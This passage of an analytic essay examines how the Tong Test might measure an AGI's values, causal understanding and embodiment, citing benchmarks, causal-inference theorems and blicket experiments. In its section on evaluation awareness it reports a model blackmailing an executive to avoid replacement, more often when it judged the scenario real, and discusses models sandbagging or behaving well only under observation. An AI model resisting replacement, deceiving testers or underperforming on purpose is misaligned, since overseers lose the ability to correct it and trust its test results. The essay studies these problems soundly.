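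Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns skill at reaching goals, which even ruthless people can have. Some philosophers would reject the thesis because they think a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and feel bound by them. To refute it, they would have to show that skill at reaching goals brings moral motivation with it. A more modest doubt is that the thesis describes what is possible, not what is likely. Training on human writing may make some combinations of ability and aims much more common than others in today's models.

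A better argument for including values is that understanding them takes intelligence. An agent that cannot tell why a crying baby matters to its parents lacks an understanding that nearly every adult has. NormAct, a benchmark listed in BIGAI's *Specialized Testing*, tests this by hiding a social norm inside an ordinary task. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, achieved the stated goal in 67.3% of cases but complied with the hidden norm in only 26.4%. When an added program first worked out which norms applied to the scene, the rate of full success rose from 24.2% to 46.7%. Many of the failures therefore came from not noticing the norm, which is a lack of ability.

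General intelligence may well require understanding human values, but a system could understand those values without sharing them. A con man, for example, has to know what his victims expect of an honest man to deceive them.

The Tong Test could accommodate this with little change, because it already divides its measurements into a U-system for abilities and a V-system for values. Its results could show that a system has high ability but poor agreement with human values, which would be a clear warning. Peng and colleagues also call for separate systems to restrain a value-driven AGI. That precaution makes most sense if a system can be an AGI and still have the wrong values.

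### Whose values count

Peng and colleagues want an AGI to follow the values of human society rather than those of particular individuals or organisations. But people within a society often disagree about values. If a mother asks a household agent to read her teenage son's messages, some people will think it should obey her, and others will think it should protect the boy's privacy.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that values already enter when somebody defines intelligence. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for example, counts only economically valuable work, which implies that other work is less important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that if large companies alone decide which values prevail, the matter becomes "a question of power divorced from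 legitimacy". They want more of the public to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

Their argument concerns the people who write definitions and tests, and does not imply that a machine must share those people's values to be intelligent. But it applies fully to a score for value alignment, because someone has to decide which behaviour earns points.

For some behaviour the choice is easy, since hardly anyone would object to comforting the baby. But an average doesn't help when families disagree. If 60% of families want guests to take off their shoes and 40% do not, an agent that follows the majority in every home will be wrong in 40% of them. It would do better to learn each family's wishes, but those cannot be the only standard either, because some families want things that society condemns.

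A workable compromise is to treat widely shared rules as limits and let each household decide the rest. Testers could then count violations of the shared rules and describe an agent's other preferences, such as liking blue more than red, without calling them right or wrong.

### Asking models what they value

The simplest way to measure people's values is to ask how much different things matter to them, and psychologists have written many questionnaires that do this. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that are closely tied to feeling and not limited to specific situations. Someone who values independence, for instance, becomes upset when it is threatened.

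Yuanyi Ren and colleagues introduced ValueBench in 2024 to test language models with questions of this kind. It draws on 44 psychological questionnaires that cover 453 dimensions of value and personality. BIGAI uses ValueBench in its assessment of value alignment.

A questionnaire gives clear numbers with little effort, but it depends on the honesty and self-knowledge of whoever answers. People can consult their feelings and remember how they have behaved. A model may agree that honesty is important because its training text mostly praises honesty, or because its developers rewarded polite and reassuring answers. Psychologists have compared people's answers with their behaviour, but that work does not carry over to models.

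BIGAI describes another programme, "Value Testing", which uses the institute's own data to assess an agent's values and whether they stay stable when testers disturb the conditions. The institute's public leaderboards contain no scores for values, so readers cannot yet check how the value half of the Tong Test works in practice or whether it distinguishes between models.

Forced choices make it harder to endorse every value at once. A person can rate both honesty and kindness as very important, but has to choose between them when asked whether to tell a hurtful truth. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a utility function could describe models' choices across many scenarios. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of numbers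 can fit its choices.

They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. This counts against the idea that models merely repeat the last opinion they encountered. But a model could make consistent hypothetical choices and ignore them when it acts, and consistent values can still be bad. Capable models also tend to be more consistent on other subjects, so consistency about values needn't come from anything that resembles caring.

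*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu et al., 2025) tested whether models' choices predict their conduct. It used 3,000 dilemmas that set 16 kinds of value against one another, including situations in which a model could deceive people or seek power. The models generally ranked privacy high and creativity low. Their priorities helped to predict risky behaviour, both in these dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate safety test. Even a harmless-sounding value such as care was predictive. This is better evidence than a questionnaire provides, because it connects the measured priorities to behaviour. However, the models made their choices only in text and did not have to carry them out.

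### Values in action

An agent may show different values when it has to act than when it answers questions. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as practical tasks, and found very different values in the two formats. They then built a larger test of 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task sets two values against each other without mentioning the conflict. In an invented example of this type, an agent has to organise a family's records and could finish sooner by opening a relative's private letters.

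Psychologists checked two model solutions for every task, one favouring each value. A language model then compares the agent's behaviour with written descriptions and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each item. An agent's adherence to a value is:

adherence = R × (sum of weight × points) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

R is the maximum score on the scale. Suppose two items are each scored out of 2, and one with weight 2 earns 2 points while one with weight 1 earns 1 point. The weighted total is 5 out of a possible 6, or 8.3 if R is 10. Dong and colleagues also rank the values by which takes priority when two conflict.

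They tested 14 models and found broad agreement. Of five moral values, loyalty had the highest average adherence, 8.01, and purity the lowest, 5.04. In a list of 14 everyday values, all the models ranked privacy last or second to last, although Chiu and colleagues had found that models generally ranked it high. The two results may be compatible, because the studies used different models, defined their values differently and compared privacy with different alternatives, such as family loyalty. Together, the results show that saying a model "values privacy" means little without naming the alternative.

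The agreement between models also comes partly from the method. Dong and colleagues emphasise that each model's average over the five moral values fell between 5.94 and 6.27. Every task sets two values against each other, so a higher score for one will often come with a lower score for the other, and the average changes little. The models differed far more on individual values. For respect for authority, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.09.

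Changing the harness could change a model's apparent values too. GPT-5.4's discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 in a basic harness to 8.48 in Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming. In 74% of 93 comparisons, a model's score for a value varied by more than one point between harnesses. The same harness could shift two models' scores in opposite directions. If values are supposed to hold across situations, these results make it hard to attribute them to the model alone.

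Deliberate instructions also had a large effect. Dong and colleagues tried to make each of three agents adopt an unnatural ranking of the five moral values. An ordinary prompt put an average of 1.3 values in their intended positions, while a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, did so for 3.7. The comparison favours skills because it uses each agent's best skill result from the fuller harnesses but tests the prompt only in the basic one. Even so, GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole ranking when given a skill. A certificate of good values would therefore be of little use unless it specified the harness and instructions, since whoever runs the agent can change both.

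### Values in real use

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by studying what a model does for its users. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, had a language model examine more than 300,000 real conversations, with personal details removed, and label the values that Claude expressed. Anthropic found 3,307 different values, and the most common were practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism.

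Real conversations include situations that no tester would think of, and they look less like tests. But users choose the subjects, and they mostly come to an assistant for help. Helpfulness will therefore be common whatever the model's other values are, and a rare emergency may not appear at all. The labels also depend on another model's judgement. A company can collect this evidence only after releasing the system, so it can't use the evidence to decide whether the system is safe to release.

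### An agent alone in a simulated home

The Tong Test proposes to observe values in scenes that set no task, but most of BIGAI's existing household tests do set one. *TongSIM* (2025), which describes the institute's simulator, lists eight types of task, such as setting a table and packing luggage, and the model receives the goal of each in words. These tasks therefore measure how well the model achieves a given goal, but not whether it would have chosen that goal itself.

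ValuePlanner comes closer because it starts without a task. Zhang and colleagues tested it with five personalities and two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. When exhausted, an ambitious agent went to bed before pursuing achievements. From a neutral starting condition, a pleasure-loving agent sought leisure and a "steward" cleaned.

People then watched 16 sequences of behaviour and ranked the agent's seven values without seeing the weights. Their rankings were clearly more accurate than random guesses, so people can infer something about an agent's values from its behaviour.

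This was an easy case, though, because the observers knew which seven values to consider and the agent's designers had told it to pursue them. It would be much harder to infer the values of an agent with hidden or unfamiliar aims. A more elaborate design also didn't make the values easier to recognise. When a language model inferred the rankings, the agreement score was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.81 for ReAct, a simple step-by-step agent, where 1 is perfect agreement.

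Zhang and colleagues also found that the same action often served two values. For example, tidying a room advanced both stewardship and the value of a safe, orderly home. An observer who sees only a tidy room can't tell which value the agent cared about.

### What moving the cup can show

The example of the cup at the edge of the table has the same difficulty. An agent that moves the cup may care about safety, or it may like things in their proper place. It may be imitating people in its training data, who usually move such cups. Or it may in effect want to pass the test, having learned to do whatever testers reward.

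A tester can separate some of these explanations by changing the scene. A neat row of glasses along the edge is tidy but unsafe, while a glass out of line and well away from the edge is untidy but safe. The table gives invented probabilities that an agent with each motive would move the glass or glasses in each scene.

| Scene | Safety | Tidiness | Imitation | Wish to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
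| One glass near the edge | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Neat row along the edge | 90% | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| One glass out of line in the middle | 10% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Suppose the tester starts by giving each of the four motives a probability of 25%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that the motive would produce the observed behaviour, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the original scene, every motive predicts that the agent will move the single glass near the edge. Seeing the agent do so therefore leaves all four motives at 25%, and the tester learns nothing about which one is at work.

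Suppose the agent also moves the neat row and leaves the out-of-line glass alone. The probability of this combination is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under safety, 0.01 under tidiness, 0.25 under imitation and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under a wish to pass. After rescaling, safety is at 63%, imitation at 20%, a wish to pass at 16% and tidiness at 1%. These two scenes help distinguish the explanations, which adding more scenes with cups at the edge could not do.

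Real agents may have mixed motives, and nobody knows the true probabilities. The wish to pass the test is especially hard to rule out. An agent that correctly guessed that the tester was looking for concern about safety would behave exactly like one that cared about safety, so its column would match the safety column in every scene.

### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this more than a theoretical worry. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts and asked them to identify which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Those models are now old, and there is no obvious reason to expect more capable ones to do worse.

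Models can behave very differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Also in 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could prevent its own replacement by blackmailing an executive. The model chose blackmail in about 55% of cases when it stated that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. Because the model sorted the cases itself, other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But a tester who saw only the cases it called tests would have thought the model much safer than a tester who saw only those it called real.

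Ability tests suffer less from this. A model that recognises a mathematics test may try harder, but it cannot prove a theorem beyond its ability. Success is therefore good evidence of ability, although a model might fail on purpose to appear weaker than it is. Good conduct during a test does not show how an agent will behave elsewhere, because a capable agent can behave well whenever it likes, just as a driver can slow down for a speed camera.

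Greater ability can thus make a value test less informative, because a more able agent is better at recognising that it is being tested and working out what the tester hopes to see. The Tong Test's scenes may be easy to recognise as tests, since few real rooms contain a crying baby, dropped money and a cup about to fall. Generating new scenes for each test stops an agent from memorising the answers but does not make the scenes look real.

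Testers could make the tests less conspicuous by including ordinary rooms where nothing needs doing. They could also run the same scene with and without obvious signs of a test, such as a visible score. If the agent moves the cup far more often when the score is visible, its behaviour depends on being watched. If it behaves the same both times, it may care about safety, or it may have recognised both scenes as tests.

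## Causal understanding and how to test for it

To test for causal understanding, a criterion of the Tong Test, researchers have to separate knowing what an action would change from knowing which events usually happen together.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels. A short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, explains them with everyday examples.

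Questions of association are about what we can infer from an observation. For example, a shopkeeper can learn from sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x.

Questions of intervention are about what an action would do. The shopkeeper can't tell from the sales records alone what would happen if he doubled the price, because customers may behave differently at the new price. P(y | do(x)) denotes the probability of y if someone makes x happen.

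Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if someone took an aspirin and her headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

A small example gives a different answer at each level. Suppose a hidden switch is on half the time. A lamp and a fan both depend on the switch, and each matches it with probability 0.9, independently of the other. A visitor sees that the lamp is on. The switch is then on with probability 0.9, so:

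P(fan on | lamp on) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now suppose the visitor forces the lamp on by connecting it to a battery. This does nothing to the switch, which is still on half the time, so:

P(fan on | do(lamp on)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The lamp is good evidence about the fan but has no effect on it. For the counterfactual question, suppose both are on. Would the fan still be on if someone had disconnected the lamp beforehand? It would, because the fan doesn't depend on the lamp.

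### Why watching is not enough

A visitor who only watched the room could not work out the figure of 0.5, however long she watched. She would find both devices on 41% of the time, both off 41% of the time, and each on alone 9% of the time. A room with no hidden switch could produce the same record if its lamp were on half the time and its fan copied the lamp except when a fault reversed the signal, 18% of the time. The two rooms differ only in what happens when somebody interferes and in what would have happened otherwise.

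| Chance that the fan is on | Hidden switch | Fan copies lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor sees the lamp on | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The visitor forces the lamp on | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Both were on, but imagine the lamp had been off | 1 | 0 |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for nearly every system, data from one level do not settle questions at a higher level without added assumptions about how the system works.

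The assumptions can be modest. If the visitor could see the switch, and knew that nothing else affected both devices, she could get the right answer without touching anything. For each position of the switch, she would note how often the fan is on when the lamp is on. She would then average the two results, weighting each by how often the switch is in that position. That gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

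A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much results can differ between the levels. A quarter of patients with a certain disease are naturally resistant to it. Only they develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with that symptom. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug harms most patients, but those who take it are mostly resistant and would have done well anyway. An agent that learned only from the hospital's records might recommend the drug to everyone.

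Experiments don't settle counterfactual questions. Suppose a trial finds that half of all headaches go away within an hour, with or without aspirin. The pill may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prolong the headaches of the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both would produce the same trial results, but only in the second case did the pill cure the patients who recovered after taking it.

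### Why a robust agent needs causal knowledge

Peng and colleagues support the criterion with the early appearance of causal reasoning in childhood and examples such as the monkey and the bananas. There is a stronger argument from mathematics. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their proof does not fully support this statement, because it would count a regulator that does the same thing in every situation as a model.

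In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent with low regret under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent's regret is how far its expected result falls below the best possible one. Their main example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. She has to judge each patient's risk without making random decisions to see what happens, so she needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

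The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to get a good result whatever else changes, an agent has to know what directly affects the result, what affects those things, and so on.

The proof shows how an observer could extract this knowledge from the agent's choices alone. In a simplified version with the lamp and the fan, an agent that cannot see the fan bets on whether it is on. The agent knows that somebody has forced the lamp on and, with probability q, unplugged the fan. If p is the chance that the fan runs when someone forces the lamp on, the agent should bet on the fan as long as (1 − q) × p is more than 0.5. The observer raises q from zero until the agent changes its bet. In the room where the fan copies the lamp, a good agent changes its bet at q = 0.39, so the observer can infer that p is 0.82. In the room with the hidden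 switch, it bets against the fan as soon as q is above zero, which means that p is 0.5. With enough bets of this kind, the observer can recover the whole causal structure behind the agent's payoff.

For perfect agents, the result holds with rare exceptions, such as environments where effects happen to cancel out. For agents with a little regret, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the regret and may leave out weak causes.

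The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and gets no practice afterwards, and that its best decision depends on the state of the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not alter that environment, which excludes most household work. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version without this restriction. The most demanding condition is that the agent does well after every mixture of simple changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones.

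No person meets that last condition, even though people are the usual example of general intelligence. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned some of the causal structure, but their theorem does not establish how much. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that can relearn by trial and error. For example, a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can manage without knowing in advance what each switch does, because it can try them.

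If the theorem supports the Tong Test's criterion, it also makes that criterion less independent of the others. A system that copes with nearly any change must already have causal knowledge, so a tester who had shown that it copes would not need to test for causal knowledge separately. Causal tests are still useful because nobody can try every change, and they might predict how an agent will cope with the untried ones.

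### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of reaching any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show that an observer can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of no more than:

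√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves goals of up to 51 steps as well as possible, so that δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1. With goals of up to 201 steps, it is at most 0.05. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate information about its world.

The observer again looks for the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals for 20 presses, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.35, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. The observer then estimates the probability by dividing 7 by 20, which gives 0.35.

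Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model because the agent's average performance was good. They proved that the method cannot work for an agent that only pursues goals for the next step, since its choices need not contain any information about these probabilities.

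This theorem guarantees less than a full causal model. Suppose a button makes a lamp and a fan come on together. An agent that knows this can achieve any goal involving the two without knowing whether the lamp turns on the fan or the fan turns on the lamp. The difference matters only when somebody alters the wiring, for example by removing the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

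*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. This version also requires the agent to be good at far fewer goals. Cifuentes points out two weaknesses. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and not the hidden state of the world, a perfect agent need not know the underlying world. The proof also sets no time limit, so an agent can reach its goals by wandering at random until it succeeds. He warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, as a household robot does.

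In both theorems, "learned" means that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

### Causal questions in text

Most tests of causal understanding use questions posed in words, as Peng and colleagues complain. In 2022, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* put such questions to GPT-3, an early language model. In one, a person sneezes at blue flowers but not at red or yellow ones, and GPT-3 had to say which flowers someone should remove from a mixed bouquet. It correctly chose the blue ones.

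A more systematic test is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its roughly 10,000 questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Each one describes a small imaginary world, with some probabilities and a list of what directly affects what, then asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treatment makes recovery more likely. Jin and colleagues calculated the answers with formal rules, then turned the problems into stories. Some stories agree with common sense, some contradict it, and others use made-up words, so a model can't rely on what it has read about real medicines. GPT-4 answered about 62% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A prompt that led it through the steps of formal causal reasoning raised its score to about 70%.

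These scores are now mainly of historical interest. A CLadder question gives the causal structure, so the model has to choose the right formula and do the arithmetic, and models have become far better at mathematics since 2023. A high score would show that a model can reason from a causal structure it is given, but not that it can discover one.

Other tests rely on knowledge of the real world, such as whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT models chose the right direction in 97% of a standard set of such pairs. Matej Zečević and colleagues replied the same year that these models may be "causal parrots". The internet contains many statements that mountains are cold because they are high, and a model that has learned which words go together in them can give the right answer without understanding how altitude affects air.

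If models only repeat what they have read, they should do worse on causal questions about events after their training data ends. A 2024 study reviewed in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) found a sharp drop in performance on such questions. The drop fits this explanation, but a model might also do worse because it lacks background facts about recent events, as would a person who had read no news for a year.

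This objection is fairly weak, because people also learn most of their causal knowledge from others. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has carried out a trial. Text also contains reports of many experiments, so a model that learns from it has more than passive observations to draw on. The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues therefore does not prevent the model from learning causal facts. A better test of understanding is whether someone can apply a fact in a situation that nobody has described. Zečević and colleagues are right that a familiar question with a familiar answer can't show this.

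### Finding out which objects work a machine

To study how children discover unfamiliar causes, psychologists use a box that lights up or plays music when certain objects are on it. They call these objects "blickets", a made-up word, and children can't tell by looking which objects are blickets. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the method in 2000. In later versions, the child also has to work out whether any one blicket turns on the box (an "or" rule) or all the blickets must be on it together (an "and" rule).

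The "and" rule is harder to discover because no single object turns on the machine. Take three objects, A, B and C, of which at least one is a blicket. The machine might follow any of 11 rules: seven in which any one blicket is enough, and four in which two or three blickets must be present together. Suppose A and B are the blickets and the machine needs both. Someone who tries each object alone sees nothing happen three times, which rules out the first seven rules but leaves the other four. Putting A and B on together turns on the machine and leaves only the correct rule. A person who stops after the first three tests, or who never considers that objects might work together, will not find it.

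*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* reports that older AI agents that learned from rewards, or by copying examples, could master the arrangements of such machines in their training but not new ones. The older language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causal structure from observations alone. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested Google's model LaMDA on text versions of psychologists' experiments, and it did worse on causal reasoning than in any other area. It scored 3.42 on a simple question about one gear pushing another but only about 1 on the basic blicket task. The study suggests, as do Peng and colleagues, that children may need to explore for themselves to learn such things, and that language alone may not be enough.

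In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues gave newer language models a text version of the test in which the model chose its own experiments. The models reliably discovered "or" rules but struggled with "and" rules, even when the evidence was just as good. The problem appeared in models of different sizes from different companies and became worse with more objects. The models improved when the researchers had them list possible rules and eliminate those the evidence contradicted.

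Adults have the same bias, while young children are more open to both rules. This makes the test harder to use as a criterion for general intelligence, since the adults who struggle with "and" machines are generally intelligent. Their expectation is also reasonable in daily life, where one working switch is usually enough to turn on a light, and it becomes a fault only when they keep it after the evidence has ruled it out.

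The children's results come partly from free exploration. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children played with a virtual blicket machine and were scored on how often they correctly identified blickets and how often they mistook other objects for blickets. Both measures are needed because a child who calls every object a blicket will identify all the real ones. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) reports that the children explored in many different ways, which suggests that they started with varied ideas about how machines might work.

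### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar world

A blicket machine has only one kind of effect. AutumnBench, which Archana Warrier and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses 43 small grid worlds with many more kinds of objects and rules. In an invented example, clicking on a cloud makes rain fall, and plants grow where the rain lands. The test-taker first explores a world without a score or goal, then takes a scored test in a related version of it.

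The 129 test tasks are of three types. The test-taker has to fill in a hidden part of a sequence of events, plan a way to reach a goal, or notice when events no longer follow the world's old rules because somebody has changed one. This last type is close to what Richens and Everitt had in mind, because a person who knew only what usually happens on the screen might not notice the change.

Warrier and colleagues found that 517 people did better than three leading models of the time. More computing power helped the models in some worlds but not in others. Those models are more than a year old, and the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires players to discover hidden rules, suggests that newer ones would do better.

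When a test rewards only winning, a player can sometimes win by finding one sequence of moves that works, without learning why it works. AutumnBench makes this harder by separating exploration from the test, because the player doesn't know while exploring which knowledge it will need.

### What success and failure reveal

A household test can give an agent credit for causal understanding that it doesn't have. An agent that moves a cup away from the edge of a table may have worked out that the cup could fall, or it may have read about thousands of cups that fell. To tell the difference, testers could change how the simulated world works. In one kitchen, the tap might run only while the fridge door is open. An agent that relied on what it had read would keep turning the tap, while one that could investigate causes would look for what else had changed when the water started.

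Remembered knowledge of physics still has value. People don't work out gravity each time they put down a cup, and a robot that already knows how ordinary kitchens work is more useful than one that has to learn this. A test could report separately how well an agent uses familiar causes and how well it discovers unfamiliar ones.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that no model scored above 5 out of 100 on a task in which an agent has to find out what some buttons do. An agent might fail such a task because it misreads the picture, tries the wrong buttons, or draws the wrong conclusion from what it saw, and only the last of these is clearly a failure of causal reasoning.

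The three-object machine shows how to tell poor exploration from poor reasoning. An agent that tries each object alone and then stops still has four possible rules left, so it can't work out the answer by reasoning. An agent that also tries A and B together has all the evidence it needs, so if it still answers "or", its reasoning is wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a blicket test that would allow this comparison, because the model alternates between guessing and testing for 45 turns, and testers can check each guess against the evidence so far. The study is about confirmation bias, the habit of running tests that one expects to support one's guess. Someone who believes that A alone works the machine might keep adding objects to A and never try the others without it.

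Another method is to let one subject explore and another watch. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), some adults chose their own tests of a blicket-type machine, while each of the others saw only a partner's tests. Both groups then had to identify the objects and the rule. In the same study, six language models, including GPT-5, explored the machines for themselves, with 24 trials for each rule.

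Testers could extend this comparison to models and also vary the form of the evidence. Suppose a model finds the rule for 30% of machines when it explores using pictures, 40% when it explores using written descriptions, and 85% when it reads a record of a thorough explorer's tests. Its main weakness would then be exploration, which would account for 45 percentage points of its failures, compared with 10 for perception. Better reasoning could add at most the remaining 15. Someone who saw only the 30% score might conclude that the model understood little about causes.

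Simulated worlds also make it possible to check answers to counterfactual questions. In the medical example of Bareinboim and colleagues, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. They could calculate this only because they had invented the disease and knew how it worked. No experiment on real patients could reveal the figure, because a patient who died untreated can't be returned to the same state and given the drug. But a simulator can save the complete state of a room, including the random numbers it is about to use, and run the same minute again with one change. A tester could ask an agent whether the cup would have fallen if the child had not pulled the tablecloth, then rerun the scene to find out. This works for objects and simulated characters, but not for a real person playing the child's mother through a headset, because the tester can't return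 her to her earlier state.

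## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Under the Tong Test, an agent without a body would not count as generally intelligent, even if it had learned from reading why cups fall. But "body" can mean several things, and a good argument for requiring a robot body may be a weak argument for requiring a simulated one.

### Four grades of embodiment

A system that works only with text can read that a cup is near the edge of a table and reply that someone should move it, but it can't look at the table or touch the cup.

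A system without a body can act in a digital environment and observe the results. A model does this when it plays the games in ARC-AGI-3, or when it edits a program, runs it and reads the error messages.

A system with a simulated body sees a room from one position, has to go around the sofa to see what is behind it, and can lift only what its hands can hold. A physical body has the same limits, but in a world that nobody programmed, where drawers stick and a broken cup can't be reset.

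Peng and colleagues would accept either kind of body, so their criterion excludes only systems that work through text or software, however capable they are.

### Bodies for practical work

Peng and colleagues want AGI to have a body so that it can take part in people's lives and work. Some work, such as lifting a patient out of bed, needs a physical body. But a program that keeps accounts or books flights also takes part in human life, and it needs only an interactive digital environment. A simulated body is useful for fewer jobs. Peng and colleagues suggest one, a teacher who appears in a virtual world and uses robot arms for demonstrations.

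This is a reason to want machines with bodies, but it doesn't show that a machine without one lacks intelligence. A surgeon who breaks both wrists can't operate until they heal, but she is as intelligent as before. Peng and colleagues say only that embodied AI could be "a promising technology path for AGI", and there may be other paths.

Whether the definition of AGI should include physical skill also depends on what people value. Some definitions count only cognitive tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this choice ranks mental work above physical work and can influence which systems developers build.

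### Whether words need a connection to things

Another argument is that a system without senses can't understand its own words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) discusses his example of a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A reader who knows no Chinese looks up a character and finds only more characters, which she then has to look up too. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, according to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015). Because the dictionary defines symbols only by other symbols, the reader never reaches anything outside it.

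*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. Our senses let us tell things apart and sort them into categories, and the names of these categories form a basic vocabulary that is directly connected to the world. Other words don't need this direct connection, because we can build their meanings from the basic ones. For example, someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can recognise a zebra from the description "a striped horse".

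His target was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models work differently, but *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several writers have extended the problem to other kinds of representation. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it to text, treating text as no more grounded than any other symbols. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through words. He also distinguishes Turing's original test, which covers only language, from a version that also requires the machine to match human abilities with a robot body.

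The grounding argument supports a physical body more strongly than a simulated one. An agent that has operated only in a simulator can connect the word "cup" to the simulator's cups but has never encountered a real one. It is much like Putnam's brain in a vat, which Ma and colleagues used to argue against language models. If their argument is sound, it also counts against agents that BIGAI trains entirely in simulation.

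For some words, the argument may not require a body. A fixed camera could provide examples of zebras, though a system would probably have to lift things to learn directly what "heavy" means.

The premise that AI systems know only text is no longer true of many current models. Multimodal models also learn from pictures, so they can connect the word "zebra" with the appearance of zebras. Someone who accepts Harnad's argument could reply that a photograph doesn't respond to anything the model does. But some models also learn from actions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot. Its training data include camera images and joint movements recorded from robots. If grounding requires a connection between words, perception and action, these models have at least some grounding.

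### Thinkers without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers denies that thought requires the senses. In his 2023 address to the American Philosophical Association, published as *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), he considers "pure thinkers", who think but have never had senses or even mental images.

The idea resembles a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that the man would still be certain of his own existence. Chalmers notes that this man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses he isn't using.

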